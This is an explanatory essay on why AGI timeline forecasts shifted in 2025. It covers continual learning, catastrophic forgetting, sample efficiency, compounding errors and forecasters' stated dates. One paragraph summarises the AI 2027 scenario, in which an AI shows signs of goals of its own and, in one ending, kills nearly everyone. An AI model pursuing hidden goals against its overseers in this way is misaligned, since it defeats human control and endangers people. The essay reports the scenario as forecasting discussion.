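# Continual learning and agent reliability as reasons for longer AGI timelines in 2025

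## How timeline estimates work and where they stood in early 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. Companies, researchers and forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive, known as AGI timelines. These estimates reach policymakers. In March 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic included its own estimate when it announced its recommendations to the White House.

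Wiblin (2026), in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how timelines shortened after OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, o1 and o3. In the second half of 2025 they lengthened again, past where they had been before those models appeared. People who moved their estimates later, or who already held long ones, pointed to models that do not learn on the job, learn inefficiently from experience and fail on long tasks. In 2026 coding agents improved sharply and several forecasts moved earlier again. A forecast date can move without anyone having learned much, so these shifts alone do not show whether the weaknesses were new information in 2025.

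### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model receives text from books, websites and code and computes a probability for each possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous amount of writing produces a model that can continue almost any text. Developers then train it on human judgements of its answers, which makes it follow instructions.

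When training ends, the developer freezes the model's weights, so every user gets the same weights and conversations don't change them. The model can still adapt to its current input, such as a style guide or a correction the user has just typed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it disappears when the input does. A new employee, by contrast, keeps what they learn in their first months on the job. Continual learning is this kind of lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

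The reasoning models came out of a further stage of training, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or coding tasks with automated tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, often with long stretches of intermediate working. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the working in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy, but each attempt provides very little information. Wiblin points out that the working may run to hundreds of pages and receive a single mark, with no indication of which page went wrong. How serious a limitation this is became a subject of dispute in late 2025.

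Training improved the reasoning of o1 and o3, and these models also had far more time to work on each question than earlier ones, which had mostly answered straight away. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports how the best known scores changed. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the best score rose from 2% to 24% with o3. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in Python software, it rose from 55% to 71.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where 1 marks the level of human experts, it rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the lead at the end of 2024.

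Enthusiasts hoped that the skills models gained on checkable problems would carry over to messy ones, such as organising an event, where no program can check the result. Wiblin recalls that this seemed reasonable because training models to follow instructions had generalised very well across user requests. If reasoning had generalised as well, capabilities might have risen very fast.

Much of the excitement concerned agents, which are language models that use tools to finish a task in a series of steps. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is done or the attempt fails. TIME reported in January 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

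### Why a median date can slip with no news

A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over dates. Someone who says "AGI in 2031" usually means a small chance of next year, a larger chance spread over the following decade, and a remainder trailing off past mid-century. The median is the date by which arrival has 50% probability, and the mode is the single most likely date. Most AGI forecasts have a long right tail, because AGI could arrive very late but cannot arrive earlier than now, and this tail makes the median later than the mode.

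Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years. In January 2025, this forecaster's median is the summer of 2031. The mode is 2025 itself, because the coming year has a 10% chance, the year after it 9%, and the next 8.1%. If 2025 passes without AGI and nothing else changes the forecaster's mind, the chance is still 10% a year, so the median is still 6.6 years away, in the summer of 2032. The published date has moved a year later, although the forecaster's opinion of AI has not changed.

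The median of a more peaked distribution moves less in the years before the peak. A second forecaster with the same median might believe that AGI needs several more years of chip-building, and so give 2025 only 1% and each of the years around 2031 about 20%. After a quiet 2025, she removes the 1% and rescales the rest, so her new median is the point where the old distribution reached 50.5%. At 20% a year, the extra half a percentage point adds about nine days. Her median barely moves until the peak arrives. If the early 2030s then pass without AGI, only the tail remains, and her median can jump by years.

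With a long enough tail the slip outruns the calendar. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a standing question on a website that pools predictions from many forecasters. Around February 2025 the pooled forecast had a quarter of its probability before October 2026, half before April 2030 and three quarters before April 2038. If October 2026 comes with no AGI, the first quarter vanishes and the new median sits at the old 62.5% mark. Reading between the quartiles puts that somewhere around 2033, a slip of about three years in twenty months, with no disappointing result anywhere. (The sum treats a crowd as one person with a fixed view, so it is rough.)

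A forecaster whose AGI date moved a year later during 2025 may therefore only have been accounting for the year that had passed, and one whose date stayed the same may have come to expect faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median AGI date of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who now leads the project, as 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. Either his distribution was sharply peaked, or he thought progress in 2023 and 2024 was fast enough to offset the two years that had passed.

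### Opinion in early 2025

Estimates had been shortening for years before o1. The Metaculus median for AGI was fifty years away as recently as 2020, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. By the start of 2025 it was July 2031, according to Wiblin. The median in the February copy of the question is fifteen months earlier, so changes of a few months deserve little weight. The question's definition of AGI is also awkward. It requires general robotic abilities, which makes it hard to meet, but it doesn't require completing long projects independently, so 80,000 Hours argues that a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

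Company leaders expected AGI sooner. Altman wrote on 5 January 2025 that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI", as the company had long used the term. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence* (2025) noted that his post gave no date. In a Bloomberg interview from the same period, he guessed that AGI would come during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and called AGI "a very sloppy term". OpenAI itself has defined AGI in two ways that could be met years apart. TIME quotes its definition as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, while VentureBeat quotes it as AI systems generally smarter than humans.

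Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away". By AGI he meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He gave this estimate while acknowledging that models at the time lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistent performance across tasks, and the ability to invent a scientific hypothesis as well as test one.

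Anthropic, Dario Amodei's company, gave the earliest dates and avoided the term AGI. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. In its March recommendations, it narrowed the estimate for "powerful AI" to late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, operate any interface available to a person doing digital work, control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections, and work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks.

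Forecasts from outside the companies varied widely. According to 80,000 Hours, the estimate from a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in the same survey a year earlier. Around the turn of 2025, half of the 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a forecasting and education project, expected such machines by 2030. The two surveys described the milestone in nearly identical words but reached different groups. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and most of its respondents with AI experience had five years or less.

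*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, received the most public attention. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research, and each generation helps build a better one, leading by early 2028 to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task. Before then, warning signs appear that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to keep racing or slow down. The scenario has an ending for each choice. In the race ending, which its authors thought more likely, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

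Readers often took the title *AI 2027* as a forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the take-off had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, as co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been inconvenient. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly "80th percentile fast". Eli Lifland told Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that his own median for AGI was then about 2031. When the team revised its forecasts months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, and the AI Futures Project complained that this misstated how far its views had moved.

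The story drew on a forecast of an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. One method extended the trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The other method estimated when AI would top out on RE-Bench, then added time to close the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real engineering.

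Both methods relied on judgement. Lifland told Filan that the first version gave 45% probability to exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% to growth faster than exponential and 10% to something slower. He reasoned that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and a curve that must reach infinity has to bend upward. He thought the method's two biggest limitations were that it is hard to say where the curve bends and that people disagree widely about how long a horizon full coding automation requires. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives his 80% interval for the superhuman coder as 2026 to beyond 2050, with a median of 2030.

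### Telling new evidence from an old view

Three questions help to separate arguments that rested on new evidence in 2025 from arguments that put a familiar view in new words.

When a forecaster changes an estimate, it matters whether the reason given was already known at the time of the previous one. In January 2025, Hassabis named long-term memory as a missing piece and still estimated three to five years to AGI. If he had moved to ten years that autumn because models lack long-term memory, the lack itself could not have been the reason, since his earlier estimate already allowed for it. He might still have learned that the gap was harder to close than he had thought, because a year of failed attempts at a known problem is new evidence.

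An observation from 2025 is evidence about AGI timelines only if short and long timelines predicted it differently. If someone gives even odds to AGI before 2030 and AGI after 2040, and then sees something twice as likely under the later date, the odds become two to one for the later date. If the observation was equally likely under both, the odds stay even, however disappointing it felt. Benchmark scores were a poor test of this kind. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's scores about as well as people who expected them later, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests a possible reason: a person can hold long timelines because she thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing, and then she has no reason to expect low scores.

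It is often hard to tell whether a published timeline moved, and for what reason. Many commentators never publish a distribution, and a range such as Hassabis's is hard to check against a later one. Even a clear number with a stated reason needs care. When Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, he credited the argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work, but added that events such as the pretraining slowdown (the shrinking gains from ever larger pretraining runs) had probably prepared him to believe it. His median moved by one year, and a forecaster who sees a constant 10% chance of AGI every year would make the same shift after a year with no news.

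## The same three objections before 2025

All three objections that people raised in 2025 against short timelines appear in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at New York University and Meta, gave at Harvard in March 2024. LeCun (2024) listed persistent memory among the things AI systems lacked. He complained that reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials", while a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours. He also argued that a language model's chance of giving a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He and others had already made these arguments at greater length, some of them years before chatbots existed.

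### Learning a new task without losing the old one

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Training on a new task changes those weights, and nothing in the new examples protects the weights an old task needs. Researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) cites several earlier papers on it, the oldest by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989.

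A toy network with two weights shows the mechanism. It multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is 1, so the first weight must be 1 and the second can be anything. Suppose it is 0. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct answer is 3, but the network outputs 1, which is 2 too low. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, moves each weight in proportion to its influence on the error. Here both have equal influence, so each rises by 1, making the weights 2 and 1. The network now gets task B right but outputs 2 on task A. Weights of 1 and 2 would have solved both tasks, and training on a mixture of both tasks would have found them.

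Developers usually avoid forgetting by mixing in this way. Language model pretraining, for example, shuffles together text of every kind. A system that keeps learning after release would have to store its old examples and replay them alongside the new ones, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the memory needed grows with the number of tasks.

Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), keeps no old examples. After task A, the algorithm estimates how much each weight matters to that task. During task B it adds a penalty for moving the important ones:

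L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of task A. F_i, which comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, measures how sharply performance on task A falls when that weight changes. λ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A. In the toy network, F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so the first doesn't change, the second rises to 2, and the network gets both tasks right. Equally stiff springs would hold back both weights and leave both answers wrong.

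The first test of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) used images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order, so the network had to learn to recognize the digits again. With plain gradient descent, performance on the first task fell sharply as soon as training on the second began. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC let the network learn many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors.

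A harder test trained a game-playing network on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each at intervals. Each game was worth at most one point, for human-level play. The plain network never learned more than one game and scored below 1 out of 10, while the network with EWC learned several. But the EWC network also needed a separate component to recognise which game was being played, a store of recent experience for each game, and a few weights reserved for each one. EWC also protected what the network had learned about a game only after it had played that game for 20 million frames.

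These results showed that forgetting is not inevitable in small networks trained on tasks with clear boundaries. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks*, a 2021 review, called EWC promising but its wider applicability unresolved. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in a paper with the original's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again using altered images of digits. They found much less forgetting and slightly slower learning of new tasks. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) describes an attempt that predates EWC, a 1987 network by Hinton and Plaut with one set of weights that changed easily and another that resisted change. It adds that nobody had shown this design could cope with many new tasks.

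Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who included Demis Hassabis, called the lack of continual-learning algorithms "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence". Eight years later, in January 2025, Hassabis estimated that AGI was three to five years away. The paper used "continual learning" to mean learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, which is narrower than what people meant by it in 2025. A network that takes 20 million frames to learn a new skill could meet the paper's definition if it kept its old skills, but it still wouldn't learn the way a new employee does.

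### Learning from little experience

The standard set of handwritten digits has 6,000 training images of each digit, and by 2012 the best networks read them almost as accurately as people. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that a person can learn a new written character from a single example, then draw new versions of it, break it into strokes and invent similar characters.

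Their other example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing program, the deep Q-network (DQN), trained on it for the equivalent of 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the professional gamer it was compared with, and reached less than 10% of the gamer's score. Later versions reached 83% and 96%, but one of them had reached only 19% after 116 hours and was barely better than random play after two. Two of the paper's authors watched a couple of minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional's average within about 20 minutes of practice. People could also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the DQN would have needed retraining.

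A reviewer objected that comparing human players with the DQN on Frostbite was unfair because people bring years of related experience to the game, while the DQN starts from nothing. The reviewer argued that the two are therefore solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people will need comparable prior knowledge.

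Language models changed this argument, because pretraining gives them a large stock of prior knowledge and in-context learning then lets them pick up a pattern from a few examples. The size of the remaining gap depends on what counts as experience. In his Harvard lecture, LeCun estimated that a person would need 170,000 years to read a language model's training text, but that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as the model because the optic nerves carry so much. He concluded that text alone is insufficient. The same figures also mean that a child is not obviously the more efficient learner, at least measured in bytes.

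In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, proposed defining a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it had met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

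On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by adding data. Chollet imagined a large table of game situations with a good move stored for each. In a new situation, the program copies the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else. He thought the deep learning of 2019 worked in much the same way, though he accepted that later methods might generalise better.

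Chollet also distinguished the process that learns from what it produces. The algorithm that trains a game-playing network counts as the intelligent system, and the finished network is a "skill program", a frozen version of what the system could do at that moment. A released language model fits the description of a skill program fairly well. In-context learning doesn't change this, because a skill program may have a working memory and adapt within a task. The distinction between a learner and its frozen product was therefore already part of the efficiency argument in 2019.

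To measure efficiency, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of changing grids and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the knowledge he took to be innate in people, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Critics have doubted both the test and his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it, while *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Chollet offered his definition only as a useful one among many. His worry that systems can gain skill without learning efficiently has held up well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found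 systems with similar ARC scores whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

Inefficient learning does not by itself imply a late date for AGI. If data and computing power are cheap enough, a developer can train a model on the important skills one after another. The argument for delay then depends on some valuable skills having no data to buy.

### Errors that compound with length

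Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. LeCun argues that if e is the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The formula appears in notes on a talk he gave at MIT in July 2023, also titled *Objective-Driven AI*. By March 2024 he claimed in his slides that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them.

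The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) grants in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but it describes real models only if errors are independent and cannot be undone. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun conceded on Lex Fridman's podcast that independence is a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along.

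The result changes a great deal if the model can correct its mistakes. Suppose it goes wrong at each step with probability e and, once off track, recovers at each step with probability r. Over a long run, the share of time it spends on track settles at r/(r + e). If recovery is ten times as likely as error, that share is about 91%. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero. A model that writes out its working before it answers has a chance to correct mistakes, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards any working that ends in the right answer, even if the model made a mistake and caught it.

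The formula is also less discouraging than it looks, even for a model that cannot correct itself. The length at which half the answers are correct is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate e doubles that length. Steady reductions in the error rate would then mean steady growth in the length of task a model can manage.

Some mistakes do fit LeCun's assumption. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot restore it, and a model that never notices a mistake will not correct it. The formula doesn't show how often agents make such errors, so that has to be measured.

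Another reason LeCun expected trouble on long tasks was that nobody, he said, knew how to train a system to plan at several levels of detail. In an interview from the same month, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he gave the example of a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller breaks the trip into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then breaks getting to the airport into finding a taxi and so on, down to standing up from the chair, and revises the plan along the way. LeCun said a language model could produce the upper levels, but only for situations resembling its training data. The slides also listed maths, reasoning and the use of tools among the things these models were not good for. Within a year, o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath more than tenfold, so part of that list was soon out of date.

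### Ranking AI by the length of task it can do

In the 2023 post *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale for AGI based on the difficulty of longer tasks. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time t per task.

| Time the experts get | Examples of what the system must do better |
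|---|---|
| 1 second | answer trivia, recognise objects, judge grammar |
| 1 minute | answer questions on a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients |
| 1 day | develop a new app, run an experiment, review a paper |
| 1 month | found a startup, supervise a large project, become proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | nearly everything |

Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 had reached the one-second level, were close to one minute, and were a couple of years from one hour. He thought staying coherent over time was hard even for people. Models also move further from their training data the longer a task runs. Training on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers collect fewer examples. His scale is more demanding than METR's later time horizons, which cover mostly software tasks and don't require a model to beat most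 experts.

Ngo also made predictions for the end of 2025, each of which he thought more likely than not. Neural networks would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, and would design, write and distribute whole apps by themselves. The best humans would still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". When Daniel Kokotajlo asked in the comments how long that would take, Ngo guessed six or seven years, assuming that t grows tenfold every year and a half. He said he could be persuaded to halve or double the rate.

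Kokotajlo broadly agreed with the predictions for 2025 but expected AI to overcome nearly all the remaining limits by the end of 2027. He thought that AIs good at tasks of about half an hour would quickly generalise to longer ones and speed up the research that produced their successors. The two forecasters' dates for multi-day work were therefore years apart, but they expected much the same limits at the end of 2025. An agent's failure to carry out a multi-day plan that year could not have settled their disagreement.

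The researcher Steven Byrnes disputed the scale, arguing that what a person does during a month matters more than the month's length. While designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, he had spent a month or two developing concepts specific to that device, until he could immediately answer unfamiliar questions about it. He doubted that text in a model's input could ever replace this, and observed that no input would turn GPT-2 into its much larger successor GPT-3. He expected language models to soon be able to follow the plot of a very long novel, which might also take a person a month, but he thought they would never be able to do a month of original lidar research without new algorithms. Ngo replied that his scale already covered such research, since it would take a 1-month AGI. Byrnes's comment is closer than any of the 2016 papers to the complaint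 about on-the-job learning that became prominent in June 2025.

### Patel and Karpathy before 2025

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made that complaint prominent. He had already set out much of the case in December 2023 in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic about whether ever larger language models will lead to AGI. The Skeptic says that models trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input still reason poorly, which suggests that they don't generalise. He also says that they cannot learn by insight. A child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system sees the night sky differently from then on. A single copy of Copernicus would not do this for a model with no other astronomy in its training data, because training works through many tiny adjustments.

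The Skeptic points out that common benchmarks don't test whether a model can do a job for a month. The closest available test was the original SWE-bench, on which GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems and Claude 2 solved 4.8%. The Believer answers that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model succeeds even one time in a hundred, because developers can reward that success, raise the success rate and move on to longer tasks. The Skeptic replies that nobody had yet shown that reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities.

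Results over the following year favored the Believer in that exchange. o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the same test. That score is not directly comparable with the 2023 figures, but the difference in problems cannot explain so large a gap. The Skeptic's point about insight still stood, since o3's weights were as fixed after release as GPT-4's.

Patel gave a 70% probability that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and 30% that the Skeptic was right. He later put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60% on the Limitless Podcast. The passing of time explains little of that drop, because a period without AGI would lower 70% to 60% on its own only if he had given AGI a 25% chance of arriving in that period. However, both figures are round numbers and may not describe quite the same event.

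Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, became the best-known proponent of the argument that unreliable agents mean longer AGI timelines in October 2025. A search found no dated AGI estimate from him before 2025 to compare with what he said then.

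## June 2025 and the argument from missing on-the-job learning

Patel (2025) made the complaint in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay published on his podcast's website on 2 June with the subtitle "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". Some of his guests expected AGI in two years and others in twenty, and he explained why his own estimate was slightly later than many of theirs.

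His evidence came from the more than 100 hours he had spent building small tools with language models to help produce the podcast. The tools rewrote automatic transcripts to make them readable, picked out clips to post on social media, and helped him write essays passage by passage. These are short, self-contained, text-in, text-out jobs, so they ought to suit a language model well. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at them, and wrote that the experience had lengthened his timelines.

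Patel thought that a model's first attempt at many tasks may be better than an average person's, but that its hundredth attempt is no better than its first. He thought people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He gave the models' lack of such learning as the reason large companies had not reorganised their work around them. The usual explanation was that the companies' managers were too conservative.

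### Why instructions do not replace practice

A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never played either. Each time a student fails, the teacher improves the instructions. Patel argued that no child would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. A person trying to teach a language model is in the same position as this teacher, because every session starts from the same weights and the user can only rewrite the prompt.

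Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, does change the weights, but Patel objected that someone has to design the training. To teach a model his editors' work by reinforcement learning, he would have to build a separate practice environment, with its own scoring, for each part of the job. His editors had become very good without this, by noticing small things and thinking hard about what the audience liked. He could imagine a smarter model inventing its own practice problems from a general comment he gave it, but he thought this sounded very hard to build and did not know how widely it would work.

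Models do improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote each paragraph himself and showed it the result. After about four paragraphs the suggestions became good. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up about his style.

Written summaries were the obvious way to preserve some of what a model learned during a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses a long session into a summary and continues from that. Patel expected this to work poorly outside software, where less of what workers know is already written down. Even in software, he found that Claude Code often undid optimisations he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

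In May, Patel had interviewed Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, white-collar tasks were so valuable, and data about them so easy to collect, that companies should automate them within five years. Douglas agreed, provided the companies had enough of the right data. Patel replied in the essay that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person learned his preferences. He argued that more data would let models do more subtasks but would not make them able to work as employees. He did not show how he arrived at the 25%, and his direct evidence came from one small company.

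The same reasoning made Patel expect enormous effects later. Once models can learn on the job, copies of one model will work in many jobs and pool what each copy learns, which no group of human workers can do. He thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly even if nobody further improved its algorithms. He also expected some warning, because companies would rush out an early version that worked badly before anyone had one that learned as people do.

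### Even odds on 2028 and 2032

Patel described his probability distributions as very wide and named two dates on which he would take an even bet.

He thought that by 2028 an AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This would include finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices, filling in the form and sending it to the tax authority. He thought that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as deeply as a human editor would.

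Neither date is an estimate for AGI. He wrote only that AGI was "this decade or bust", and immediately softened that. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. He argued that this growth could not continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. Progress would then depend on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones, so the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply. The resulting probability distribution has much of its weight before the early 2030s and a long tail afterward.

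He reached the two dates by analogy. He thought computer use, meaning AI that operates ordinary software through the screen, was where language models had been at the time of GPT-2, and that doing the taxes would be as big an achievement as GPT-4. OpenAI had taken four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For on-the-job learning, he noted that GPT-1 had come out seven years earlier, so there could be a great deal of progress in another seven. Analogies like these show how much can change in a given time, but they are weak evidence of how hard a particular unsolved problem is. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site made this objection, arguing that continual learning could take decades if it needs a new architecture.

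In the essay Patel said that Douglas and Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, and he gave three reasons to bet against this. First, an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each attempt uses a lot of computing power and yields little feedback, and processing images uses even more. Second, there is no large stock of recorded computer use to pretrain on, as there was for text. As a comparison, he quoted Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, which said that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough computing power. Third, simple ideas take a long time to get working. By his count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, although training a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers sounds easy.

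The researchers' forecast was more conditional than the essay made it sound. Douglas told Patel that he did not expect an AI to do his taxes with a high degree of trust by May 2026. Asked about the end of that year, he said it would happen "if someone cares about it", and that one person could solve the problem in a month. He predicted without conditions that agents would reliably handle receipts for company expense reports. He saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering, and said that AI companies had put coding first because it was more valuable and somewhat easier to score. He thought computer use was late because too few people were working on it, whereas Patel blamed the difficulty of the problem. A failure to automate taxes by the end of 2026 would not have shown which explanation was right, since Douglas could still have said that nobody had cared enough.

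### What a model keeps from training and from its context

A model can learn a writer's style from four paragraphs, but it had to read trillions of words in training to learn to write. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel suggested that the difference is partly due to how much the model stores for each token it reads.

His example was Llama 3, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, a figure that also appears in Willison's *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*. Each weight takes up 16 bits, so the space available in the weights is

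(70 × 10⁹ weights × 16 bits) / (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.07 bits per token.

The context works differently. As the model reads, each of its 80 layers computes two lists of 1,024 numbers for every token, called a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer computes a third list, compares it with all the stored keys, and mixes together the values whose keys match best. The model therefore has to keep every key and value for the whole session, in a store that engineers call the KV cache. At two bytes per number, this takes

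80 layers × 2 lists × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 320 kilobytes per token,

or about 2.6 million bits. The ratio between the two figures is about 35 million, as Patel also worked out in a footnote to a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026).

Karpathy agreed that the difference mattered. He called the knowledge in a model's weights "a hazy recollection" of what it read long ago and compared the context to working memory. A model asked about a book gives a roughly correct answer from its weights, but a much better one if the user pastes in the chapter.

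But the ratio measures storage, and a model does not learn 35 million times more from a token in its context than from one in its training data. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token, and the cache uses about 150,000 times that. Most of the space holds the results of computations on the token and the text before it, in a form that later layers can use directly. The figure for the weights is an average, and a fact that appears in a million documents affects the weights far more than one that appears once.

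A model can't remember everything by keeping it in its context because the cache would be too large. A context of a million tokens would need a cache of about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights. In the May interview, Patel mentioned an estimate that people think at about ten tokens a second. At that rate, six months in a job, or roughly 1,000 working hours, comes to 36 million tokens and a cache of about 12 terabytes for a single user. Newer designs store much less per token, but the cache still grows with everything the model reads, while the weights stay the same size.

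One commenter on the June essay, who said he had worked on the problem for almost three years, argued that in-context learning is already continual learning. He saw a person's whole career as one long session and thought the right solution was to put all of it into the context, without summaries. He said that contexts were about a million times too short for a software engineer's career, that long ones were very expensive to run, and that extra examples hardly helped after the first few. He thought better architectures could solve all of these problems, and he more or less agreed with Patel's timeline.

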